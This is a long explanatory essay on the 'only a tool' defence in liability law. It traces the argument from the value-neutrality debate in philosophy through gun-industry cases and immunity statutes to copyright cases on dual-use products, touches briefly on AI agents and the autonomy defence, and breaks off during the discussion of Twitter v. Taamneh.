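# The "only a tool" defence in technology liability, from firearms to AI agents

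## What does it mean to say that a technology is only a tool?

The tool defence is the argument that the maker or supplier of a technology is not responsible for harm done with it, because the technology is neutral and the user chose the harmful use. Its best-known form is the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Phone makers have used versions of it after car crashes, and a fertilizer maker used one after a bombing. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too.

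The phrase "only a tool" can refer to a philosophical claim about whether objects can carry moral value, or to a group of arguments in tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. People easily confuse the two, but a company can lose the philosophical argument and still win the lawsuit. Regulators also use the term "technological neutrality" in an unrelated sense, to mean that rules should not depend on the technical means a business uses to provide a service (*Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, 2025).

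### Can an object carry values?

The value-neutrality thesis holds that artifacts have no moral value of their own and that only their uses do. A knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one, and on this view only those uses can be judged morally. Most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but it is still common outside philosophy, and people readily apply it to AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, quotes a participant who said "There's no such thing as bias in an AI" and argued that bad data might produce biased output, but "the AI didn't do that".

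The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its fullest defence in a 2014 chapter that takes the gun slogan for its title. Boaz Miller, also a philosopher, reconstructs the argument in two steps in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If artifacts held values in any interesting sense, an observer could find those values by examining the artifacts, but no observer can. Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the Long Island parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered them built low so that buses could not carry Black New Yorkers to the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt suggests that nobody could point to the racism in the blueprint. It gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks the height as a value and the depth as plain engineering. Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves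 that person to act, so in his view only people hold values. He also worries, on moral grounds, that anyone who finds values in machines will soon blame machines for their own choices.

Miller answers that an artifact's material properties can reveal its values. Under his test, an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. His clearest example is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Such values also last. Attitudes to race in America changed a great deal after Moses, but his bridges stayed as low as he built them. Miller also points out that arms companies and dealers use the claim that technology is neutral to escape responsibility for what their weapons do.

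The weakest part of Miller's test is probably the phrase "no other reasonable justification". A manufacturer can nearly always find one; the bars on a bench also help older people stand up. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, accepts Miller's conclusion but faults his argument for it. Someone who shares Pitt's outlook can accept every physical fact about the bench and still insist that there is nothing in the metal itself that is against homeless people. Heyndels thinks the underlying mistake is to treat an artifact as a lump of matter. A list of a hammer's mass and dimensions can't capture the fact that it is a bad hammer. Even describing it as a hammer requires mentioning what it is for and what its makers intended. Researchers can investigate functions and intentions with ordinary evidence, as historians did when they argued over Moses.

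On this account, a technology's function can change or arise by accident. Alfred Nobel, by most accounts, did not intend dynamite for killing people, but its use for killing helps explain why people kept making it. In a 2009 video, an HP camera was called racist because it followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels counts this as a harmful function even if nobody intended it, and one the designers may be responsible for if their ignorance was culpable.

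David Morrow (2013) disputes a different version of the thesis in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*. As he formulates it, an invention can do harm on balance only if its users act in ignorance or have "vicious" preferences, meaning ones that deserve condemnation. Even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral by that standard, since nobody without vicious preferences would have built them. Morrow still thinks the thesis is false, because technologies change what people must give up to choose an option. He imagines Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes six hours of travel, so she goes to the local playhouse. A fast train cuts the travel to two hours. If the extra pleasure of Broadway is worth more to her than two hours of travel but less than six, she switches, though her preferences have not changed.

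With industrial fishing gear, the same mechanism as in the train example does damage. Each boat gains by taking more fish, and a captain who holds back alone saves nothing, because the others will empty the sea anyway. Television involves a different weakness, people's tendency to prefer a small pleasure tonight to a larger benefit years away. Morrow denies that these users are vicious, and argues that if technology is neutral only in a world of moral saints, its neutrality has no practical importance. John Danaher, discussing Morrow in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is less sure, and thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. Even so, Morrow's cases are awkward for the tool defence in a way that the benches are not, because the defence depends on blaming a guilty user, and here the harm builds up from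 thousands of people behaving more or less normally.

### Why the philosophy leaves the law open

Pitt's claim that artifacts can never embody values seems easy for critics to attack, because a single good counterexample would refute it.

The critics had the easier task, because a single value-laden bench refutes the claim that all artifacts are neutral. Refuting it does not establish much about any particular rifle, phone or program, and a court has to judge a particular product. Morrow says that rejecting neutrality does not settle whether society should penalize inventors. His reasons are that an invention's effects are hard to predict and that penalties for bad guesses would discourage useful work, though he does not think they are necessarily decisive.

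People draw legal conclusions from the philosophy anyway. OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) describes an AI debate in which people often say that the technology is neutral and that legislators should therefore regulate its uses and leave its design alone. The essay rejects the premise. The inference is doubtful too, because someone can carelessly put even a perfectly neutral object into the wrong hands. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs down Petra. Owen was careless whether or not the car embodies any values. Conversely, a divided bench may embody contempt for the homeless, but a city that installs one ordinarily commits no tort.

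Owen's case contains most of the basic legal concepts. Negligence is carelessness that injures someone to whom the careless person owed care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) breaks it into parts that the injured person must prove:

- a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care towards the person who was hurt;
- a breach of that duty;
- an injury that the law recognises;
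- causation, which includes proximate cause, the legal limit on how remote a harm may be from the conduct that helped to cause it.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller must pay for an injury caused by a defect that its product had when sold. Foreseeable misuse is improper use that a maker should expect and may have to guard against, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Secondary liability is liability for another person's wrong, for example for aiding or inducing it. Attribution is the legal step of treating a machine's output or act as that of a particular person or firm.

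Duncan's guilt does not clear Owen, because several parties can be liable for one wrong. That point is long settled, and Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026), a handbook for people suing the gun industry, rests on it. It is harder to say when a user's wrong does clear the supplier, and American lawyers disagree about it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a careless supplier is liable for the harms whose likelihood made its conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this rule with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. In one version, a malicious train driver sees the car and hits it on purpose. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. The carmaker is not liable in either case, because nobody could have expected such a thing. If the train driver's act had been foreseeable, a jury could have divided the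 damages between the driver and the carmaker.

Goldberg and Zipursky think this misdescribes what judges do. They argue that courts treat another person's wrong as special even when it was foreseeable. They cite decisions in favour of phone makers after crashes by distracted drivers, of lenders who financed cars for bad drivers, and of a fertilizer maker whose product terrorists turned into a bomb. Cases against owners who leave their keys in the ignition are closer. Even the Restatement's drafters acknowledge that, when a thief steals the car and hurts someone, the states that bar a suit against the owner outnumber those that allow it in the typical case by about two to one.

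An established exception, negligent entrustment, covers Owen. Many states follow a rule, quoted in Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, that anyone who supplies an object to a person likely to misuse it through "youth, inexperience, or otherwise" can be liable for the resulting harm. The rule's reach is contested. In a 1989 Vermont case, a great-aunt paid for a car for her grandnephew, who had no licence and had failed several driving tests. The court let his injured passenger sue both her and the dealer. Goldberg and Zipursky consider that decision marginal. They argue that the doctrine depends on continuing control over the object, and that this is why most states that have considered the point do not treat an outright sale of a car as entrustment. On this view, a garden shop may sell a hedge trimmer to a customer whom the owner knows to be irresponsible. The reasoning applies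 less well to a service that runs on the seller's own computers, because the seller can still cut the customer off.

### Seven arguments inside the defence

A lawyer who tells a court that a product is only a tool has to turn the phrase into something the court can decide. It usually becomes one or more of these:

1. The product worked as designed. A kitchen knife that cuts a cook's finger is sharp because knives should be. The injured person may answer that the design itself was defective, often by pointing to a safer feasible one.
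2. The user's choice broke the chain of causation. A driver reads a text message and hits another car. "It is the driver's responsibility to drive with due care," an Indiana court held in 2004, rejecting a claim against a phone company.
3. The product has substantial lawful uses. A photocopier will reproduce a whole textbook without permission, and it will also copy a lease.
4. The supplier did not know or intend. A taxi driver takes a passenger to a bank, and the passenger robs it. The driver helped, in a sense, but had no idea.
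5. The content came from someone else. A customer pins a false accusation against a neighbour to a café's noticeboard, and the café owner wrote none of it.
6. The thing is not a "product". A cookbook with a dangerous recipe may be perfectly well printed and bound. The reader's complaint is about the words, and strict product liability grew up around physical goods.
7. A statute bars the suit. Several American states with ski resorts protect the operators from claims over the inherent risks of skiing. Congress has passed immunity statutes of much wider effect, for the gun industry in 2005 and, in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for online services that carry other people's content.

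A defendant who wins on one of these arguments can still lose on the others. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he plans to stab. The shopkeeper can truthfully say that the knife worked as designed and that knives have lawful uses, but neither point answers the charge that he knowingly helped. The arguments also need different evidence. Engineers can assess whether a safer design was feasible, while a supplier's emails may show what it knew. An immunity statute can end a case before anyone examines this evidence.

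### Blaming the machine

All seven arguments direct attention away from the supplier, and several direct it towards a human user. The autonomy defence is instead that the AI system itself caused the harm, not its developer (the company that built it) or its deployer (the person or organisation that put it to work). This defence has become easier to imagine with the arrival of AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction.

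Danaher's essay for the IEET explains that the view of technology as neutral was attractive because, for most of history, a human could be praised or blamed for every effect of a technology. A technology that pursued its own preferences would break this pattern and challenge that view. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that artificial agents are already counterexamples to the neutrality thesis, since their models can include representations of moral values. They cite experiments in text-based games, where agents with such models behaved more ethically than agents without them.

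None of this obviously helps a developer. If engineers can build moral restraint into an agent, they seem responsible when it is missing. Heyndels warns against using the idea that technology is value-laden to shift responsibility onto "some kind of non-human agency", and says that the point of calling artifacts value-laden is to remind their creators of what they are responsible for. One participant in *Method, Mind, and Morality* went further and saw a danger in AI being only a tool, because an AI built without the capacity to refuse would let ill-intentioned people do massive harm.

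A company cannot easily argue both that its program is only a tool and that the program acted autonomously. Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent orders a thousand chairs that nobody wanted. Evidence that the program merely carried out instructions makes it harder for the developer to argue that it acted independently, while evidence of independence weakens the claim that the user chose the order. American procedure lets a defendant plead inconsistent defences, but a jury will want to know which account is true. California's AB 316 bars AI developers and deployers from using the autonomy defence in civil suits.

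Under older law, the machine's independence matters less than one might expect. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer may have to pay when an employee driving a company car on company business carelessly causes a crash. The employer can owe damages even though the employee has a mind and a will and made the mistake without anyone's instruction.

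## When does a gun maker answer for what a buyer does?

An employer is liable for an employee's careless driving because the law recognises a relationship between them, but a gun maker has no such relationship with the person who fires the gun. The maker usually sells to a distributor, which sells to a shop, and the shop's customer may keep the gun, resell it or lose it to a burglar. Shooting victims have nonetheless sued American gun makers since at least the early 1980s, mostly without success.

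Until 2005, lawsuits against gun makers over buyers' actions failed mainly because judges would not extend the common law, the body of rules that courts develop case by case. Since then, the makers have also had a federal immunity statute. Defendants in other industries can borrow the common-law arguments, but the statute protects only the gun business.

### The suits before 2005

In January 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a New York federal court. The trial judge threw out their claim that the guns were defective but let them argue that the makers had sold the guns carelessly. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the plaintiffs claimed that the companies oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York. They also faulted the makers for taking no precautions against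 straw purchasers, who buy guns for other people.

Seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 makers, and the jury found 15 of the makers negligent. It awarded damages against only three, all for the shooting of Stephen Fox by a friend, which left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, and its maker was unknown, so the judge divided the award of about $4 million by market share. Beretta had 6.03% of the national handgun market, so it owed $241,000.

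The federal appeals court then asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether state law imposed any such duty on gun makers. The state court said no, explaining that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. People generally have no duty to control what others do, even when they could. The exceptions depend on a relationship, such as that between parent and child or a railway and its passengers, which puts the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm and limits the number of possible claimants. The same court had earlier ruled that a landlord with broken door locks owed no duty to a passer-by whom an attacker dragged in from the street. In the gun case, the possible claimants numbered in the thousands, and several sales, and sometimes a theft, separated each maker from each shooting.

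The evidence was also thin, with nothing to show that better marketing would have kept a gun from Fox's friend. The proposed reforms would have cut off honest dealers along with crooked ones. The plaintiffs cited cases about defective dynamite and about propane with too little added odorant, but something was wrong with those products, while the trouble with the guns was, if anything, "that they work too well".

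The judges left open the possibility that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying a distributor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was consistently selling into the trafficking market. Federal figures for 1998 showed that 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns that investigators traced to current dealers. But a dealer with many traces might be corrupt or might just sell many guns, and the federal agents who asked a maker to help trace a gun did not tell it why they were asking or what they found. According to the New York Appellate Digest, an intermediate New York court distinguished *Hamilton* in *Williams v. Beemiller* (2013) because the plaintiffs had alleged a specific link between the defendants and the wrongdoers.

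California's leading case, the state Supreme Court's *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc* (2001), arose from a shooting in July 1993, when Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building. Two of his three weapons were TEC-DC9 pistols made by a Florida company, Navegar, and he had fitted them with trigger devices that made them fire in rapid bursts. The victims argued that Navegar was negligent to sell such a pistol to the general public at all, because it suited mass killing and had no legitimate sporting or defensive use. According to the court's opinion, one of the company's brochures for retailers promised "Weapons that are as tough as your toughest customer", but the police found no evidence that any advertisement had led Ferri to buy the pistols, and the victims did not base their claim on the advertising.

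California already had a limited immunity statute, a 1983 law under which a gun was not defective in design merely because its benefits failed to outweigh the harm it could do when fired. The victims replied that they were suing over Navegar's conduct and had never called the pistol defective. The majority saw no real difference, because the victims called selling the pistol to the public careless only because of the kind of pistol it was, and every product liability case involves a sale to the public. The 1983 law allowed suits claiming that a maker should have chosen a safer alternative design, but the victims made no such claim. Justice Kathryn Werdegar dissented because she thought the statute did not cover a claim about negligent distribution.

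*Merrill* is therefore weaker support for the tool defence than its outcome suggests. The intermediate court had found a common-law duty not to increase the risk that guns already pose to society, but the state's highest court reversed it on the basis of the statute. California repealed that statute the following year. *A Farewell to Arms*, a law-review comment from the period, predicted that suits in California would now succeed, but acknowledged that courts in states without immunity statutes had consistently refused to hold makers liable. Congress intervened before courts had much chance to test the prediction.

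### What the 2005 Act bars

By then cities, as well as victims, were suing the gun industry. New York City sued makers and wholesalers in 2000, alleging that they had created a public nuisance by knowingly supplying the illegal market. The industry was winning most such cases but had to pay to defend them all, and it suspected that the suits were meant to force it to accept gun controls that legislatures would not pass. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). In the Act's findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress warned that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" could expand liability.

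The Act covers guns, ammunition and their component parts. It defines a "qualified civil liability action" as a civil suit, whether for money or a court order, against a maker, seller or trade association over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of such a product. The Act bars these suits from every federal and state court, and it required judges to dismiss immediately the ones already under way.

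Several kinds of suit fall outside the definition, and three of them matter most here:

- **Defects.** A person can sue over an injury that results directly from a defect in design or manufacture, if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. If the shooter fired deliberately and committed a crime by doing so, the Act treats that choice as the sole proximate cause of the injury.
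- **Negligent entrustment.** A victim can still bring this claim over a gun, but only against a "seller". That means dealers and importers here, so the exception is of little use against a manufacturer.
- **Knowing violation of a statute.** A maker or seller can be liable if it knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception, because the claim needs an underlying, or predicate, violation.

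The proviso on defects writes into law one of the oldest forms of the tool defence, that the user caused the harm. The owner of a pistol that goes off when dropped can still sue. But a murder victim's family cannot argue that a safer design would have stopped the killer, however good their evidence, because Congress has already decided that the killer's crime caused the death. Makers of other products have to persuade a judge or jury in each case that the user was the cause.

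This leaves the predicate exception as the main way to sue a manufacturer over a crime. Most disputes over it concern the word "applicable", because almost any general law could apply to a gun sale in some sense. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ended New York City's nuisance suit under the Act. It limited the exception to statutes that expressly regulate guns, statutes that courts have already applied to gun sales, and statutes that clearly implicate gun sales without mentioning them. The state's general nuisance law fit none of these categories.

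### The Sandy Hook families' marketing claim

Connecticut's highest court read the word much more broadly. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. Nine families sued the companies that made and sold the rifle, including Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand. They first argued negligent entrustment, claiming that selling a military-style rifle to civilians at all meant entrusting it to a group in which some people were bound to misuse it. The court rejected that theory in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019).

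The court allowed a narrower claim to continue, by four votes to three. The families said that Remington had advertised the rifle to civilians as a weapon for attacking people, and that this broke the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. Because this claim concerned how Remington had promoted the rifle, it did not matter that the rifle worked perfectly or that the sale was lawful. The majority held that a consumer law is "applicable" to gun marketing if it is "capable of being applied" to it. *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, objects that this reading makes the exception so broad that it defeats the rule. It notes that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excludes statutes that merely restate general tort law.

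In February 2022 the insurers of Remington, which was bankrupt, settled with the families for $73 million. No jury ever decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman, who had not bought the rifle himself. The Connecticut court had warned that such influence would be very hard to prove, and the *Merrill* record shows why. *Soto* is good authority that a company can be sued over how it promotes a lawful product, but the families never proved their claim at trial.

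### Mexico's case against the manufacturers

The US Supreme Court first considered the Act in a suit by a foreign government. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet ranks third in the world for gun deaths, as the legal journalist Amy Howe explains in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*. The Mexican government says 70% to 90% of the guns its police recover at crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it filed suit in Massachusetts against seven American manufacturers and one wholesaler, seeking billions of dollars.

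To fit within the predicate exception, Mexico had to show that the defendants had knowingly broken a statute. It chose aiding and abetting, which means knowingly and substantially helping another person to commit a wrong. The wrong was the illegal sale of guns by American dealers to traffickers and their straw purchasers. Mexico alleged that the makers helped in several ways:

- they kept supplying dealers whom they knew to be selling illegally;
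- they set no rules for dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales;
- they designed and advertised guns that the cartels liked.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but in January 2024 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, revived most of the argument, using a thought experiment. In it, a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer stand together at the border. The manufacturer passes ten guns through the distributor to the dealer, who hands them to ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel agents. The manufacturer then changes its advertising to please the cartel and supplies more guns. Anyone would call that helping the cartel, and the judges thought Mexico had described something "fairly analogous". Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author signed a brief supporting Mexico, quotes the thought experiment in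 full.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a person who aids and abets a crime must take an active step to advance it and want it to succeed. She relied partly on the Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, about a social media company whose users included terrorists. Celis (2025), in *US Supreme Court*, highlights the passage most relevant to other industries, which says that an "ordinary merchant" is not liable for every criminal misuse of his goods, even if he knows some will occur. He becomes liable if he goes beyond selling on the open market and takes steps to promote the crime and "make it his own".

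The justices did not doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally or that the manufacturers knew it, but this general knowledge was not enough. Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale that a particular maker had assisted. It had accused the whole industry of helping an unknown number of unnamed dealers, and the Court required signs of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance" to support so broad an accusation. The complaint showed makers selling to everyone on the same terms. The makers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think that the makers often learned what individual dealers were doing. Mexico said that federal agents gave the makers tracing information, but the Court was not persuaded that the makers regularly received it.

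Much of the disagreement between the two courts comes from how they picture gun sales at the border. The First Circuit describes a manufacturer that can see the eight cartel agents, while the Supreme Court describes one that is two sales away and sees an order from a wholesaler. A supplier that dealt directly with its users and kept records of what they did would look more like the First Circuit's manufacturer.

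The rest of Mexico's case failed more easily. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025) explains that the Court classed the makers' failure to police dealers as "passive nonfeasance", or inaction. Inaction rarely makes someone an accomplice, particularly in an industry the government already regulates heavily. Mexico's complaint about removable serial numbers failed for the same reason, because it faulted the makers for not making the numbers harder to remove.

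Mexico tried to use the guns' design and marketing to show the missing intent. It argued that a company may be courting the cartels if it makes military-style rifles and gives some guns Spanish names or decorates them with scenes from Mexican history. Kagan answered that ordinary people also buy these products. The AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country, and Mexico News Daily's *US Supreme Court throws out Mexican lawsuit against gunmakers* reports that the Spanish-language models may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A feature that attracts both groups does not show that the maker wanted to sell to criminals. The result might well be different for a feature that only criminals wanted.

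After the ruling, Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, stated the tool defence in nearly its pure form. He said in a statement carried by the ABA Journal that the company makes a lawful product that millions of Americans use, and that "we are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product to hurt people". The Court's ruling was narrower than that. Mexico needed to prove aiding and abetting only because the Act had barred its ordinary claims for negligence and public nuisance. A company in an industry without an immunity statute can still face those claims, and neither requires proof that the company wanted anyone to commit a crime.

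In separate opinions, two justices suggested stricter readings than the majority's, according to Celis. Clarence Thomas suggested that the predicate exception may require an earlier finding, in a separate case, that the defendant had broken the law. Otherwise, he said, a company might have to defend itself against what is really a criminal charge without a criminal defendant's protections. Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico's basic mistake was failing to allege specific violations of any statute. In her view, it was blaming the industry for practices that legislatures had "declined to prohibit". The majority required neither an earlier finding nor allegations of specific violations.

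The Court also did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses, so it is still unclear how many criminal acts can come between a gun maker's violation and the harm without ending the maker's liability. It did not choose between Connecticut's broad reading of "applicable" and the Ninth Circuit's narrow one either. A complaint that named the dealers and showed what the makers knew about them might have survived. Mexico had also sued five Arizona gun dealers directly, and that case was at the evidence-gathering stage when the Court ruled.

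### State laws written to fit the exception

Jackson's objection does not apply where a legislature has prohibited the practice. New York designed a 2021 law to serve as the predicate statute. The Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) describes the law's two requirements. Members of the gun industry may not knowingly or recklessly contribute, through unlawful or unreasonable conduct, to a condition that endangers public safety in the state. Everyone who makes or sells guns for the New York market must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent the guns from being unlawfully possessed, used or sold.

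The second command greatly weakens the argument about inaction, because it gives gun makers a duty to act. A maker that set no rules for its dealers had merely failed to act in Mexico's case, but in New York it may have broken a statute. Reasonable controls can include screening buyers, securing stock against theft and guarding against straw purchases.

The industry's trade association and fourteen companies, including Glock and Smith & Wesson, sued before anyone had used the law against them. They argued that the law was an attempt to bring back exactly what Congress had forbidden. In July 2025 the Second Circuit upheld it because, unlike the general nuisance law in the 2008 case, it names the gun industry and regulates it directly, so it fits the predicate exception. Because the companies had challenged the law as a whole, they had to show that it could never be validly applied, and they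 failed. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with little enthusiasm. His separate opinion left room for challenges to particular uses of the law, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits* (2025).

On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves New York's law in force, and several other states have passed similar ones. New York has already used the law to sue distributors of unfinished gun parts that buyers assemble into untraceable "ghost guns". According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026), the state accuses one of them, Indie Guns, of advertising its goods as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE". If the state can prove this, it will have the kind of evidence that Mexico lacked, because that slogan seems unlikely to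 attract many lawful customers.

### The Glock conversion suits

The pending suits against Glock raise the harder question of whether a gun maker is responsible for shootings with pistols that others have illegally modified. Glock's ordinary pistols fire one shot for each pull of the trigger, but a small, cheap and illegal device called a Glock switch makes them automatic. Glock does not make the switches. Somebody else installs them, and the shooting that follows is usually a further crime. The plaintiffs say that Glock knows how easily criminals can convert its pistols and should have changed the design.

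In most industries this would be an ordinary design-defect claim about foreseeable misuse. The federal Act bars such a claim when the shooter has committed a crime, so Chicago, which is suing Glock in Illinois, has relied on a state statute like New York's. In July 2025, immediately after the New York ruling, the city pointed out the similarity to the judge in its *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

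Other governments have also sued. Minnesota's suit was still pending in mid-November 2026, when detectives in the county that includes Minneapolis announced the seizure of nearly 1,000 Glock switches (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*). Delaware's attorney general sued in October (Reynolds, 2026, *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*). None of the suits appears to have reached a verdict. They are probably firearms law's closest parallel to the problem of a general-purpose product whose safety limits users can easily remove, so a judgment on the design question would interest lawyers well outside the gun industry.

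Some states have banned the sale of convertible pistols without waiting for the courts. Glock argues that Connecticut's ban does not cover its guns and is unconstitutionally vague if it does (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). A federal judge temporarily blocked that ban in October 2026 (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). New York's ban also faces a challenge, and Glock sued over Maryland's in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

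Congress could end the liability suits before any court decides them. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would widen the immunity in the 2005 Act by rewriting that Act's definitions. Like the 2005 Act, it would require judges to dismiss any pending barred suit immediately.

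## When does supplying a product with lawful and unlawful uses make the supplier a party to misuse?

Suppliers of video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections have never had an immunity as broad as the gun industry's. When customers used these products to copy films and songs illegally, copyright owners sued the suppliers because suing millions of users individually was impractical. Those suits produced much of the American law on products with both lawful and unlawful uses. The law of aiding and abetting, under which Mexico's case against the gun makers failed, applies to similar questions for crimes and torts in general.

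### Sony and the video recorder

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners were taping the studios' programmes off the air. The studios sought damages from Sony and an order to stop it selling the machine, but sought nothing from the owners. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), surveys by both sides showed that people mostly recorded a programme to watch it once at a better time and then erased it, though many had also built up libraries of tapes.

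The Copyright Act had no rule for when one person was liable for another's copying, so Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed one from patent law. Under the Patent Act, a company can be liable for knowingly selling a component "especially made" for infringing a patent, but not for selling a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Suppose an inventor patents a new lock. A workshop that sells a cylinder fitting only that lock is probably helping people to copy it, and a court can presume that it means to. A hardware shop is not liable for selling screws, even if some customers use them to build illegal copies. If the inventor could stop those sales, the patent would in effect cover screws.

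Stevens reasoned the same way about video recorders. Selling copying equipment does not make the seller an infringer if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The professional sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter, testified that they did not mind it. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of the programming on television, and a ban would have overridden the wishes of owners who did not object. Stevens also held that recording for later viewing was lawful as fair use, even without permission. He did not set a figure for how much lawful use counts as "substantial".

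The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. According to the law professor Tyler Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the justices first voted five to four against the company, which won only because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind. By then Americans had bought about 10 million video recorders, up from 800,000 at the time of the trial.

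Stevens also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers came "at the moment of sale". He set aside several earlier cases because the supplier in them had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control the copying. Sony had no control over how customers used their recorders after buying them. Online services can usually act against misuse while a customer is still using the service, but the Supreme Court did not rule on how much that matters in copyright until 2026.

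### Grokster and the promotion of unlawful use

In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners were likely to win against Napster, a music-sharing service that kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. Napster could not comply with the resulting court order and closed. Two other companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away programs that did the same job without a central index. Neither company could see who was copying what. A lower court thought the Sony rule protected them for this reason, and because people could also use the programs lawfully, for example to share Shakespeare's plays.

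In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, however many lawful uses the device has. Lawyers call this inducement. Justice David Souter explained in the opinion that the Sony rule only stops courts from presuming bad intent from the product itself, so they can still consider other evidence of intent.

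StreamCast and Grokster left plenty of evidence that they wanted people to use their software to infringe copyright. StreamCast planned to capture Napster's users if a court closed that service, and one of its draft advertisements read, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Its chief technology officer hoped a lawsuit would bring publicity. Grokster named its Napster-compatible program Swaptor. Both companies helped customers who emailed to ask how to play copyrighted films.

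Souter noted that neither company had tried to filter out infringing files, and that both earned more from advertising as people copied more. Neither fact would have proved intent without the other evidence. The draft advertisements were evidence of intent whether or not anyone saw them, because they showed what the company wanted. Ordinary technical support and software updates would not have been enough on their own to make the companies liable.

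Souter left open the harder question of whether a product used mainly for infringement fails the Sony test. The studios had asked the Court to rule that it does, and their statistician had found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Three justices thought the programs might fail the test, and another three thought they passed. Grokster closed under a settlement later that year, and a trial judge held StreamCast liable in 2006. An obvious weakness of the inducement rule is that a company with the same program and users but more discreet staff would have been much harder to sue.

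### Twitter and the nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aided and abetted it. ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew this and did too little about it.

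In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the justices took their test from a 1983 appeals court decision about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch for years while he went out burgling, and she kept the accounts for the stolen goods. Welch killed a homeowner during one burglary. The court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she had no part in the killing, because three things were true:

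- Welch committed a wrong that caused the injury;
- Hamilton was generally aware, when she helped him, that she was playing a part in something illegal;
- she knowingly gave him substantial help.

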